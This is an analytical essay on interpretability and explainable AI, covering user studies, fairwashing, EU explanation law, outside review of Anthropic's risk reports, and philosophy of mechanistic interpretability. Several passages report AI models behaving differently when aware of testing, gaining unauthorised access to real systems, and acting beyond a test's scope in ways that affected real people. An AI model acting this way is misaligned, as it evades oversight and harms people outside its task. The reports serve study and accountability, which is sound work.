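The researchers gave 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company a dataset, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and a tool for explaining the model. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input, so users can plot each effect as a curve. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made being 38 appear to raise a person's income sharply.

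The team asked about six problems and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants identified about 2.5 on average. Ten of the 11 saw that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, and eight saw that a few misclassified cases were a poor basis for improving it. The other four problems were flaws in the data that participants had to notice for themselves, and they found only 11 of a possible 44. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another reasoned that a publicly available tool must be doing something right, much as the philosophy students relied on their facilitators.

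Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the labels on some of the charts so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they rated its readiness for use about as highly as the others did. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds thought the model was ready. For each type of chart, at most 5.6% could accurately say what the score meant.

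People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. This partly supports the reply about experts, but some of the relationships were weak. The correlation between experience and confidence in the model was −0.27, so experience accounted for about 7% of the variation in confidence. One participant with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties.

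Some of the survey's participants may not have been experts. The researchers recruited partly through social media, accepted anyone who rated their own experience at least 3 out of 7, and discarded 56 of 253 responses for gibberish or repeated text. The remaining participants spent about 44 minutes on unfamiliar data. Mechanistic researchers, by contrast, may spend months on one model and often write their own tools, so probably far more than 5.6% of them know what the numbers on their charts mean.

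It is less clear that they would avoid inventing an explanation to fit a display. The annotators who examined BERT for Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. Someone who knows exactly how a direction works mathematically can still think its top ten sentences have something in common.

*Gamut* (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019) reports that professional data scientists tailor explanations to their audiences and must balance simplicity against completeness. A mechanistic researcher who briefs a regulator faces the same trade-off, and the regulator may not be able to check the explanation.

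The reply holds only if mechanistic researchers are much better than Kaur and colleagues' participants at noticing when a display is wrong, and if they check their interpretation against the model before anyone acts on it. Both can be measured. An experimenter could secretly shuffle some of the labels in a set of SAE feature descriptions for a trained network, then ask researchers which descriptions they would rely on. If they accepted 70% of the genuine descriptions and 60% of the shuffled ones, their expertise would be doing little to protect them from wrong labels. A second group could look for a planted flaw in the model without the tool, to show whether the tool helped at all.

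The apartment experiments also suggest an easy precaution. A researcher could write down what a feature or circuit ought to do before opening the display, and then change the activations to see whether it does.

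## Transparency and the power to act on it

An applicant could receive a faithful explanation of why she was refused, understand it perfectly and still have no way to change the decision. Many scholars in STS and law see this as the main problem with transparency. It would remain even if HCI researchers found an ideal way to present explanations, because the problem is who controls the model and the decision.

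### Secrecy, training and complexity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people can't tell how an algorithm reaches its results. Its owner may keep it secret. People may lack the technical training to read it. Or it may work at such a large scale, and so differently from human reasoning, that even its developers can't follow it.

Research on model internals can make a complex model easier to understand. If researchers showed that a loan model's refusals depended mainly on late payments and the size of the loan, people could discuss those two factors instead of billions of numbers.

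It helps much less with the lack of training. A specialist can explain a finding in plain words, but the applicant then has to trust the specialist, much as the philosophy students trusted their workshop's facilitators.

Interpretability research does nothing about companies' secrecy, which also limits what researchers can study. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations. Outsiders can therefore study open-weight models, but not the proprietary ones that cause much of the concern about safety. A company that keeps a model's weights secret also decides who may look for problems in that model.

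Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, extend Burrell's scheme. They point out that people may not know a company is scoring them, in which case they can't ask for an explanation. They also distinguish an inscrutable model from a nonintuitive one. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too many and too entangled for a person to work through. It is nonintuitive if a person can follow the rules but can't see why they make sense.

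Suppose a bank's model subtracts two points from the score of anyone who applies after midnight. The rule is easy to understand, but an applicant would want to know what the hour has to do with repaying a loan. People who apply at night may be more worried about money, or they may be nurses coming off a late shift. Examining the model can't settle whether the bank should use the rule.

Selbst and Barocas consider explanations of a model "necessary but not sufficient" for the purposes of law, which usually include judging whether a decision was justified. They argue that people make this judgement by intuition. It works when the reason is plainly bad, such as race, or plainly good, such as missed payments. But it fails for strange patterns, and developers value machine learning largely because it finds patterns nobody had thought of.

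Selbst and Barocas therefore want companies to document how they developed a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. Mechanistic researchers can't recover this history from the weights. At best they could turn an inscrutable model into a nonintuitive one. That would be real progress, but the bank's rule about midnight would still lack a justification.

### Seeing a system and making someone answer for it

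Advocates of transparency often assume that observing a system gives people the knowledge they need to govern it. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, dispute this and list ten limits of transparency. One is that disclosure often works by shaming, which has little effect on organisations that can endure the publicity. Their example is data brokers, companies that trade in personal information and have so far resisted calls for openness.

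An organisation can also disclose so much that nobody finds the important part, for instance by printing its records on hundreds of reams of paper. Even useful disclosures leave individuals to find and interpret the information. An applicant choosing between four banks would have to do this four times. And because systems change, an account of a model's weights in March may not describe the model that refused her in June.

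Ananny and Crawford suggest looking across a system instead of inside it. For the refused loan, this would mean examining the company that supplied the model, the targets the bank sets for its loan officers, and whether anyone at the bank has the authority to reverse a refusal.

Their argument, which draws on history and theory, shows that transparency is insufficient, not that it is useless. They accept that people may need access to code to hold a system accountable. They offer questions about how to design accountability more than a worked-out design. One of the ten limits they describe is technical. The engineers of some image recognition systems had complete access to them and still could not find the source of offensive errors. Mechanistic researchers might be able to help with this limit.

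Those researchers have taken up only part of the criticism. The survey by Sharkey and colleagues credits Ananny and Crawford for the warning that selective transparency can mislead, but not for the larger claim that seeing inside a system does not make anyone answerable for it.

### Explanations chosen by the bank

Computer scientists have tested how far a company could mislead people with selective explanations. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the title word to mean promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. In their scenario, a group of people complain about a model's decisions, and the company has to explain those decisions to the whole group. The company offers a short list of if-then rules that imitates the model.

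Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that make this quantity small:

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × *K*

The error is the share of decisions on which the list disagrees with the model, and *K* is the number of rules. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often they get a particular prediction. If 30% of men and 17% of women get a loan, unfairness is 0.13. A higher β gives more weight to looking fair, and a higher λ favours shorter lists.

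The team tried this on two well-known datasets, using it to explain random forests, which combine many decision trees. From hundreds of candidate lists, they kept those at most half as unfair as the model and picked the one whose predictions most often matched the model's.

| Prediction | Groups compared | Model's unfairness | Explanation's unfairness | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
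| Earns more than $50,000 | Men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Will reoffend within two years | Racial groups | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

A separate auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important input to the income model but the least important in the explanation. Misleading one person at a time was even easier. With β at 0.9, for each rejected woman in the test, the program found a rule list that gave the same result as the model and showed no unfairness among people similar to her.

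An explanation can be mostly accurate and still hide more than half of a model's unfairness. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and the model approves 300 of the men and 170 of the women. An explanation reproduces every decision correctly, except that it counts 72 of the refused women as approved. It therefore agrees with the model in 96.4% of cases, but it shows a gap in approval rates of 5.8 percentage points when the real gap is 13. An auditor needs to know which decisions an explanation gets wrong as well as how many.

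The result for reoffending is less alarming, because an auditor could reasonably reject an explanation that is wrong about a quarter of the decisions. The explanations also fitted new people slightly less well than the group that had complained. But a follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that such explanations can also work for people outside the original group and even for other models, which would make them hard to detect. Both papers show that a dishonest company could do this, but they don't measure how often companies do.

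In the 2019 paper, technical XAI researchers also took up a legal criticism. Aïvodji and colleagues cite legal scholars for the point that the GDPR does not define what counts as a valid explanation, and they designed their experiment around that loophole.

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group without good reason. The bank could hide this without special software by telling a refused applicant that she would have received the loan if her income were twice as high, and leaving out that she would also have received it if she belonged to the favoured group.

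Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) make a general argument from such cases in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. When developers debug their own model, the people who give and receive an explanation want the same thing, but a bank and an applicant it has refused do not. The bank knows the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has a reason to choose one that is hard to contest, and post-hoc methods can produce many to choose from.

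SHAP illustrates this. For a model that simply adds up its inputs, SHAP multiplies each input's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average in a comparison group. Suppose living in a rural county lowers the score by 0.8, and the applicant lives in one:

- Compared with borrowers nationwide, a quarter of whom are rural: −0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = −0.6
- Compared with borrowers in her own county, all of whom are rural: −0.8 × (1 − 1) = 0

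Both calculations are correct. If the bank chooses the second group, the county disappears from her explanation.

An outside examiner could check whether an explanation is consistent with the decisions. But Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with enough access to do this properly would learn more by testing the decisions directly. They conclude that allowing black-box models means accepting that the company has some discretion, and that anyone who won't accept this should forbid such models and require ones designed to be understandable. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, also prefer understandable models where appropriate, but warn that they can be less accurate.

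Bordt and colleagues write about post-hoc explanations of single decisions by models that use tabular data. A mechanistic explanation should be harder to manipulate, because other researchers can test it by changing the activations. But the company still chooses which layers to examine and which tools to use. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment, SAEs at four layers revealed no feature for race, although the activations contained a signal about race that could reverse decisions. A bank using that model could truthfully say that it had searched for a race feature and found none.

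### What the law gives the applicant

European law gives refused applicants more than it did when the debate began. The GDPR gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions under Article 22 and a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Babic and Cohen note that some scholars have read this phrase as a right to an explanation, while others have disagreed.

The EU's Court of Justice has since settled part of the dispute. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore can't escape Article 22 just by having a loan officer approve whatever the model recommends. In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data,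 and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

The draft of the EU's AI Act that Bordt and colleagues analysed contained no general duty to explain decisions. It required high-risk systems to be transparent to their "users", which for a loan meant the bank, not the applicant. Article 86 of the final Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

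The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 would start to apply. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. This doesn't by itself settle when Article 86 applies. The article covers only decisions made with high-risk systems, but it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties.

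Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles the applicant to an explanation, but her right to contest the decision comes from Article 22 of the GDPR. Neither article entitles her to inspect the model's weights.

### How Anthropic uses interpretability

AI companies have their own legal and commercial reasons to want explanations. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that people need to understand powerful AI systems before relying on them. Most of the essay covers the history and uses of mechanistic interpretability and ways to speed up its progress. But Amodei also writes that the inability to see inside models is "literally a legal blocker" in areas such as mortgages, where decisions must be explainable, and that Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage in industries that place a high value on explanations.

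The legal claim is probably too strong. US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for certain refusals, and Selbst and Barocas think simpler techniques, such as identifying the most important factors in a decision, can help lenders comply. If mechanistic research did remove a legal obstacle, banks could use larger models for mortgages. Applicants might get more faithful explanations, but they would have no more power to challenge a refusal. A company that sells explanations to banks also has a reason to produce explanations that satisfy them.

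Amodei opposes requiring companies to run interpretability tests for now, because the methods are too immature for lawmakers to know what to ask for. The evidence on SAEs supports him. If a law had required a minimum automated score for a model's features, a network with random weights might have met it. He would instead require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model, so that outsiders could see who behaves more responsibly. Disclosure changes a company's behaviour only if customers, regulators or courts respond to it, and Ananny and Crawford question the assumption that they will.

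Orgad and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 analysis of internal activations during a safety audit as an example of interpretability proving useful in practice. In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested revealed misaligned behaviour that ordinary tests had missed. But Anthropic trained the model, chose the question, ran the experiment and judged the result. It reported a finding that reflected badly on its own product, which is some evidence of good faith. Outsiders still can't repeat the experiment without the weights, or find out what the company decided not to investigate.

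Recent reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments show how much outside scrutiny depends on access. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August with some passages removed. The report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the internal version and published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

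Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But the reviewers relied on the internal report alone and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted their review, although it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for two publications in November, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is a safety concern, but the same redactions protect the company's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

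METR could at least reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It could also disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had earlier written that the corresponding section in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

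Outside scrutiny can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed some relevant records. Anthropic noticed them only while gathering material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth case. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

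The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was more independent because it designed and ran its own test. It reported that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside a separate report by the institute, so readers could compare the two accounts.

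In all these cases Anthropic kept control of the weights. METR can criticise the company but has no authority to stop it from releasing a model, and the people a model might harm have no formal role in the process.

### Why accountability needs technical knowledge

Power over a company is of limited use to a regulator who can't tell whether the company's claims are true. METR's president, Chris Painter, made a related point to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, when he said that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

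Orgad and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is optimising for. That may be true, but current interpretability methods can't fully establish alignment either. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that internal evidence can reveal problems that tests of behaviour miss.

Bordt and colleagues' advice to test decisions directly suits a conventional credit-scoring program, which cannot recognise an audit, but it is less safe for a language model that can. An examiner who looked only at Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in ordinary tests would have been too reassured.

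A regulator in that position would need a method that works, access to the weights and the authority to act on what it found. Mechanistic researchers can supply only the method, so lawmakers would have to provide the access and the authority. The 2025 ruling on trade secrets offers a partial template, since it lets a court or regulator examine what a company won't show the applicant.

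## What critics and philosophers made of research on model internals

Mechanistic researchers missed much of what critics wrote about explanations, and critics have also missed some of the mechanistic research. Two recent HCI papers argue against looking for explanations inside AI models. One says little about how researchers do this, and the other describes circuits and SAEs but not the experiments that test them. Several philosophers paid closer attention to the experiments, and technical researchers have acted on some suggestions from philosophers.

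### The case against opening the black box

In 2023 Upol Ehsan asked ChatGPT to summarise a paper his own team had written. The summary read well, but ChatGPT had made up the authors' names and the publication details. It also described the paper's framework as having three dimensions instead of two, an error Ehsan almost missed. He had no way to look inside ChatGPT to find out what had gone wrong.

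Ehsan and Riedl give two reasons why opening the model is not a realistic goal for most people. Companies keep large models on their own servers, and even with full access, "we will not understand what we see". The first reason is true of ChatGPT and Claude but less true of Meta AI, which they also list, because Meta had released the weights of the Llama models behind it.

Whether the second reason holds depends on who "we" are. Ehsan and Riedl are surely right that neuron 2142 is no use to a high-school student, but researchers can learn from a model's internals, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their argument, Ehsan and Riedl name only one method for studying internals, the descriptions of single neurons that OpenAI researchers published in 2023. They don't discuss circuits, SAEs or interventions. Single neurons were easy to criticize because mechanistic researchers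 already knew that many are polysemantic.

Ehsan and Riedl's alternative is more persuasive than their case against looking inside models. They describe a salesman, Aziz, whose AI tool recommends a price and lists the factors behind it. He offers that price and the client walks out. Ehsan and Riedl would also show him what colleagues had done with earlier recommendations and why. He might then see that more than 65% of them had rejected the tool's price, and that a director had sold at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic. Aziz couldn't learn about a budget crisis that began after training by studying the model's circuits, nor could he learn from his colleagues' notes whether the model was using a client's nationality to set prices.

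### Explanations that emerge from a situation

In *Emergent, not Immanent*, presented at CHI, Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) of Sony AI make a more radical argument. They think most XAI research wrongly assumes that the thing to be explained exists inside the model, that researchers can discover it, and that the tools and the people using them hardly affect it. In their view, an explanation emerges from the model, the tool, the person and the context together.

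They draw on Karen Barad, a philosopher and physicist whose theory, agential realism, generalises an idea from quantum physics. Light that passes through two narrow slits forms bright and dark bands, but the bands disappear if physicists measure which slit each particle goes through. Niels Bohr concluded that what people observe depends on the measuring apparatus. Barad extends this to all knowledge, arguing that observer, instrument and object have no fixed boundaries until they come together in a particular act of observation.

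Morreale and colleagues write each partial reading of a model as

δ = D(*M*, *A*, *H*, *C*),

where *M* is the model, *A* the tool, *H* the human and *C* the context. A person compares several readings, arrives at an explanation and comes away with a changed outlook. The formula is only an illustration, because they don't say how to calculate D.

Morreale and colleagues, unlike Ehsan and Riedl, discuss mechanistic interpretability at some length, including SAEs, circuits and the attribution graphs that Anthropic published in 2025. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others as a model answered one prompt. To make the graphs readable, Anthropic's researchers group features that seem to mean the same thing. Morreale and colleagues looked at a group labelled "Michael Jordan" and found features that respond more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners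 than to Jordan. They point out that Anthropic traces its graphs in a simplified replacement for the model and then prunes them. They call such products simulacra, meaning copies without an original, and write that the model itself vanishes.

They mention briefly that researchers can remove parts of a model to measure what those parts contribute. They also cite the article that reports how Anthropic used interventions to check its graphs, but they don't discuss those interventions. Their ethical statement may explain why. It says that, to uphold academic rigour, they cited self-published technical works only for insight into their methods and thinking, "treating them strictly as secondary data sources". Anthropic publishes its circuits research on its own website, so under this rule a critic can treat its experiments as evidence of how researchers think, without having to answer them as findings.

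Other critics distinguish more sharply between kinds of research. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) consider it paradoxical to explain a black box with a second, simpler model, because if the second were completely faithful, the first would no longer be a black box. But they keep technical analysis of internals as one of four directions for future research.

### Swapping Texas for California

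One of Anthropic's interventions provides a test of the claim that explanations are not in the model. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer is Austin, and finding it takes two steps, since one first has to work out that Dallas is in Texas. They proceeded roughly as follows:

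1. They replaced parts of the model with a substitute made of features, much like those of an SAE.
2. They traced which features influenced which others on this prompt and dropped the weak connections. The graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin".
3. They treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activations in the original model.

When researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered Sacramento, as the hypothesis had predicted. Even if the swap always produced the capital of another state, a random choice among those 49 capitals would have only a 1 in 49 chance of being Sacramento.

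In terms of the formula, the researchers changed only *M* and kept the tool, the people and the context the same. If Morreale and colleagues mean that nothing in a model corresponds to an explanation until someone interprets it, the result is strong evidence against that claim. The researchers chose the word "Texas", but choosing a different word would not have made the model output "Sacramento".

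A follower of Barad could correctly reply that the swap was itself an act of observation, with its own instruments and observers. Agential realism is also compatible with experiments having repeatable results. But it would have fitted an answer of "Austin" or gibberish just as well as "Sacramento", so the experiment could not have counted against it, whereas either of those other answers would have counted against the mechanistic explanation.

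Morreale and colleagues also write that an explanation becomes more credible when different methods repeatedly converge on it. This is sensible, but it is hard to see why the methods would converge unless something about the model caused them to.

The claim that the model vanishes is wrong in this case. The graphs' developers admit that they "cannot guarantee that the replacement model has learned the same mechanisms", so *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses the graphs to generate hypotheses and then tests them by intervention.

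### What the swap leaves open

The swap in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* does not prove that "Texas" is the right label, because the features might matter only when the model looks up capitals. A researcher could check by asking for the largest city in the state containing Dallas and making the same swap. The answer should change from Houston to Los Angeles if the features stand for Texas, but stay Houston if they matter only for capitals. The "Michael Jordan" group shows why such checks are worth making, since a feature that responds more to air conditioners may be doing something the label doesn't describe.

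The researchers also chose which features to group and which connections to drop, and other choices might produce a different graph that passes the same test. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe such a case, in which two teams published valid-looking but contradictory explanations of how the same model performs an algorithmic task. The best evidence for Morreale and colleagues' position is a related result they cite from Maxime Méloux and colleagues, who found that a single method can generate several incompatible explanations.

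Morreale and colleagues would respond to such conflicts by showing the explanations side by side. They imagine an interface for an AI music generator in which a musician trains probes for concepts such as melody and texture, and the program finds passages where the probes disagree. If one probe classifies a string part as melody and another as accompaniment, the musician might redefine the concepts or invent new ones. Nobody has tested this interface, but it seems a good way to handle vague concepts. It is less suitable for contradictory accounts of the steps in a calculation, because at least one must be wrong. A mechanistic researcher would look for an intervention for which the two accounts predict different results.

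An intervention also can't show that the researchers asked the right question. Someone at Anthropic chose to study how a model names state capitals. The refused loan applicant might care more about why the bank uses a language model at all, and researchers can't find that out by changing the model's activations.

### Philosophers who began with mechanisms

Other philosophers have asked what kind of science this research is. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) criticize XAI's divide-and-conquer approach, in which researchers match each method to a particular situation and nobody learns how the system works as a whole. For example, when researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, the image model CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A saliency map could show that the label mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit.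 Researchers found the reason in neurons inside the model that respond to both images and text.

Kästner and Crook recommend studying a complex network as biologists study an organism. Their main example is the curve detector that Chris Olah and colleagues found in the image classifier InceptionV1. Olah's team sorted neurons by what they responded to, then followed the connections back through five layers. They found that the network built lines and early curves from simpler patterns and combined these into curves. To rule out the possibility that the neurons recognised particular curved objects, the team tested them with artificial curves in different colours and fills. Finally, they set the weights of a new network by hand to carry out the algorithm they had inferred, and it responded to images much as the original did.

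This last step is also a problem for the view that explanations are not in the model. If the curve circuit existed only in the researchers' interpretation, it would be surprising that a network built from it behaved like InceptionV1.

The example supports a narrower conclusion than the one Kästner and Crook draw from it. They hope for a holistic understanding of AI systems, but the circuit covers one ability in the early layers of an old image classifier. Google DeepMind's team has since stopped pursuing a holistic understanding. Kästner and Crook concede that mechanistic research can't precisely predict what a model will do in a particular social setting. They also see an advantage in its slowness, because politicians and the public would have more time to respond if developers had to explain a system mechanistically before using it for important decisions.

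Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, offer distinctions that researchers can use in their experiments. Researchers sometimes use "feature" to mean a direction in the activations and sometimes the thing it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first a vehicle and the second its content. The Texas experiment gives good evidence that Anthropic found a vehicle, because changing it changed the answer as predicted, but weaker evidence about the content, which might be the state of Texas or something narrower.

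Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Researchers often treat it as a problem when a larger SAE splits, say, "late payment" into "late mortgage payment" and "late card payment", but biologists study organs and cells without asking which is the true level of description. Williams and colleagues would judge each division by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene for a given purpose. Like Morreale and colleagues, they accept several explanations of one model, but they also provide a standard for rejecting bad ones.

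Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi come closest to directly contradicting the CHI paper. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that the steps a trained network computes contain implicit explanations of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. They call an explanation faithful only if it matches the model's intermediate steps as well as its answers. Suppose a model scores applicants by doubling their income and debt and then subtracting, so an income of 5 and a debt of 3 give 10 − 6 = 4. An explanation that subtracts first and then doubles, 2 × (5 − 3) = 4, always gives the right score but misdescribes the steps.

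The pair nonetheless accept much of what HCI critics say. They write that the best explanation depends on what the interpreter already believes and wants to do. Anyone who uses an SAE, for instance, assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that each lies along a direction. They therefore see a key role for HCI and the social sciences, and want more research on what makes explanations accessible to different people. Their position is consistent because people can choose how to describe a model's steps, and in how much detail, without changing which steps it takes.

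*Evaluating Explanations* adds criteria for choosing between rival accounts, taken from several traditions in the philosophy of science. One criterion, co-explanation, rewards an account for connecting observations as well as predicting each one. For two observations *x*₁ and *x*₂ and an explanation *E*, it is

log₂ [ P(*x*₁ and *x*₂ | *E*) / (P(*x*₁ | *E*) × P(*x*₂ | *E*)) ].

Suppose swapping Texas for California changes the model's answers about both the capital and the largest city. Under one theory, the model uses the same "Texas" features for both questions, so the swap should change both answers or neither, with even odds. Each change then has a probability of ½, and so do both together, which gives log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit. Under another theory, the two answers are unrelated, so both changes together have a probability of ¼, which gives log₂(¼ / ¼) = 0 bits.

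Researchers can rarely assign such numbers to a real circuit, so the criterion is more useful as a reminder than as a score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods often neglect it, along with simplicity and general laws.

### Whether technical researchers listened

Kästner and Crook's influence is easiest to trace among people who write about the philosophy of the field. Williams and colleagues cite them, as do Ayonrinde and Jaburi. Ayonrinde works at the UK AI Security Institute, so Kästner and Crook's argument has at least reached an organisation that tests models. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2026) applies a similar approach to research from OpenAI and Anthropic. Morreale and colleagues cite Kästner and Crook for the assumption that AI systems resemble organisms, but do not answer their argument about the curve detector.

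Williams and colleagues describe two cases in which technical researchers acted on other philosophers' criticisms and credited them. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets and intervened on the activations to show that the model did use the information.

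The second case concerns introspection. Early studies measured only how accurately language models described themselves. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model might describe itself accurately because it had learned about similar systems, without having any access to its own states. Long then worked with technical researchers on a better test, which measured whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs does. Lindsey drew on this work in a 2025 study at Anthropic. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald later argued that Lindsey's results show only that a model can detect that someone has interfered with its activations, not that it can identify what they inserted.

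Advocates chose these examples, and they admit that such engagement is still "a minority trend". In the first case, philosophers may also get too much credit, because NLP researchers had already begun removing information from activations to see whether a model used it.

A shared vocabulary probably helped philosophers engage with research on model internals. Many philosophers of science hold that to explain something is to find its causes, and that people find causes by changing one thing and watching another. Mechanistic researchers do the same when they patch activations, so a researcher who is told "You haven't shown that the model uses this" can run an experiment to test it. It is much less clear what a researcher should do when told that explanations are "material-discursive" performances, as Morreale and colleagues put it.

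Besides sharing a vocabulary with the researchers, these philosophers mostly approved of mechanistic interpretability, and some wrote for machine learning conferences or worked with technical teams. A hostile critic who used the same words in a sociology journal might have been no more successful than the HCI critics. The shared vocabulary also suits some subjects better than others. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that conceal information. One hides a dangerous ability from regulators, another protects home addresses, and the third withholds a diagnosis so that a patient with chest pain will seek emergency care. An intervention can show that all three conceal something, but deciding which to remove requires an ethical argument.

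### Agre's attempt to reform AI from within

The computer scientist Philip Agre had tried to combine technical work with criticism much earlier. He studied at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s, when most AI researchers thought of intelligent action as making a plan and carrying it out. Agre thought people mostly improvise in response to their surroundings. To show that a program could improvise too, he and David Chapman built Pengi, which played a video game without planning its moves.

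*Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997) explains why Agre found it so hard to change the field of AI. Part of the difficulty was that Agre's own training had made formal definitions so habitual that philosophy and social theory at first seemed meaningless. Learning to read writers such as Michel Foucault on their own terms took a long struggle. The field's vocabulary was another obstacle. "Planning" had a precise technical meaning and a loose everyday one, so colleagues could hear a criticism of the technical idea as the absurd claim that people never think ahead. They also expected a critic to offer a working alternative, which meant putting the criticism back into the terms it was meant to question. Agre concluded that a reformer needed a split identity, as both a designer and a critic.

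Mechanistic researchers who read the CHI paper may feel much as Agre did when he first read Foucault. Words such as "feature" and "belief" have both a technical meaning and a looser one, as "planning" did.

Ehsan and Riedl describe human-centred explainable AI as a critical technical practice, and report a study of social transparency with people who use AI in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare. But they design what surrounds a model, whereas Agre rebuilt the kind of program he was criticising. Levinstein and Herrmann's method is closer to Agre's, because they tried to replicate the belief probes before criticising them. They asked whether the probes could detect lies, but Agre also wanted critics to question a field's aims.
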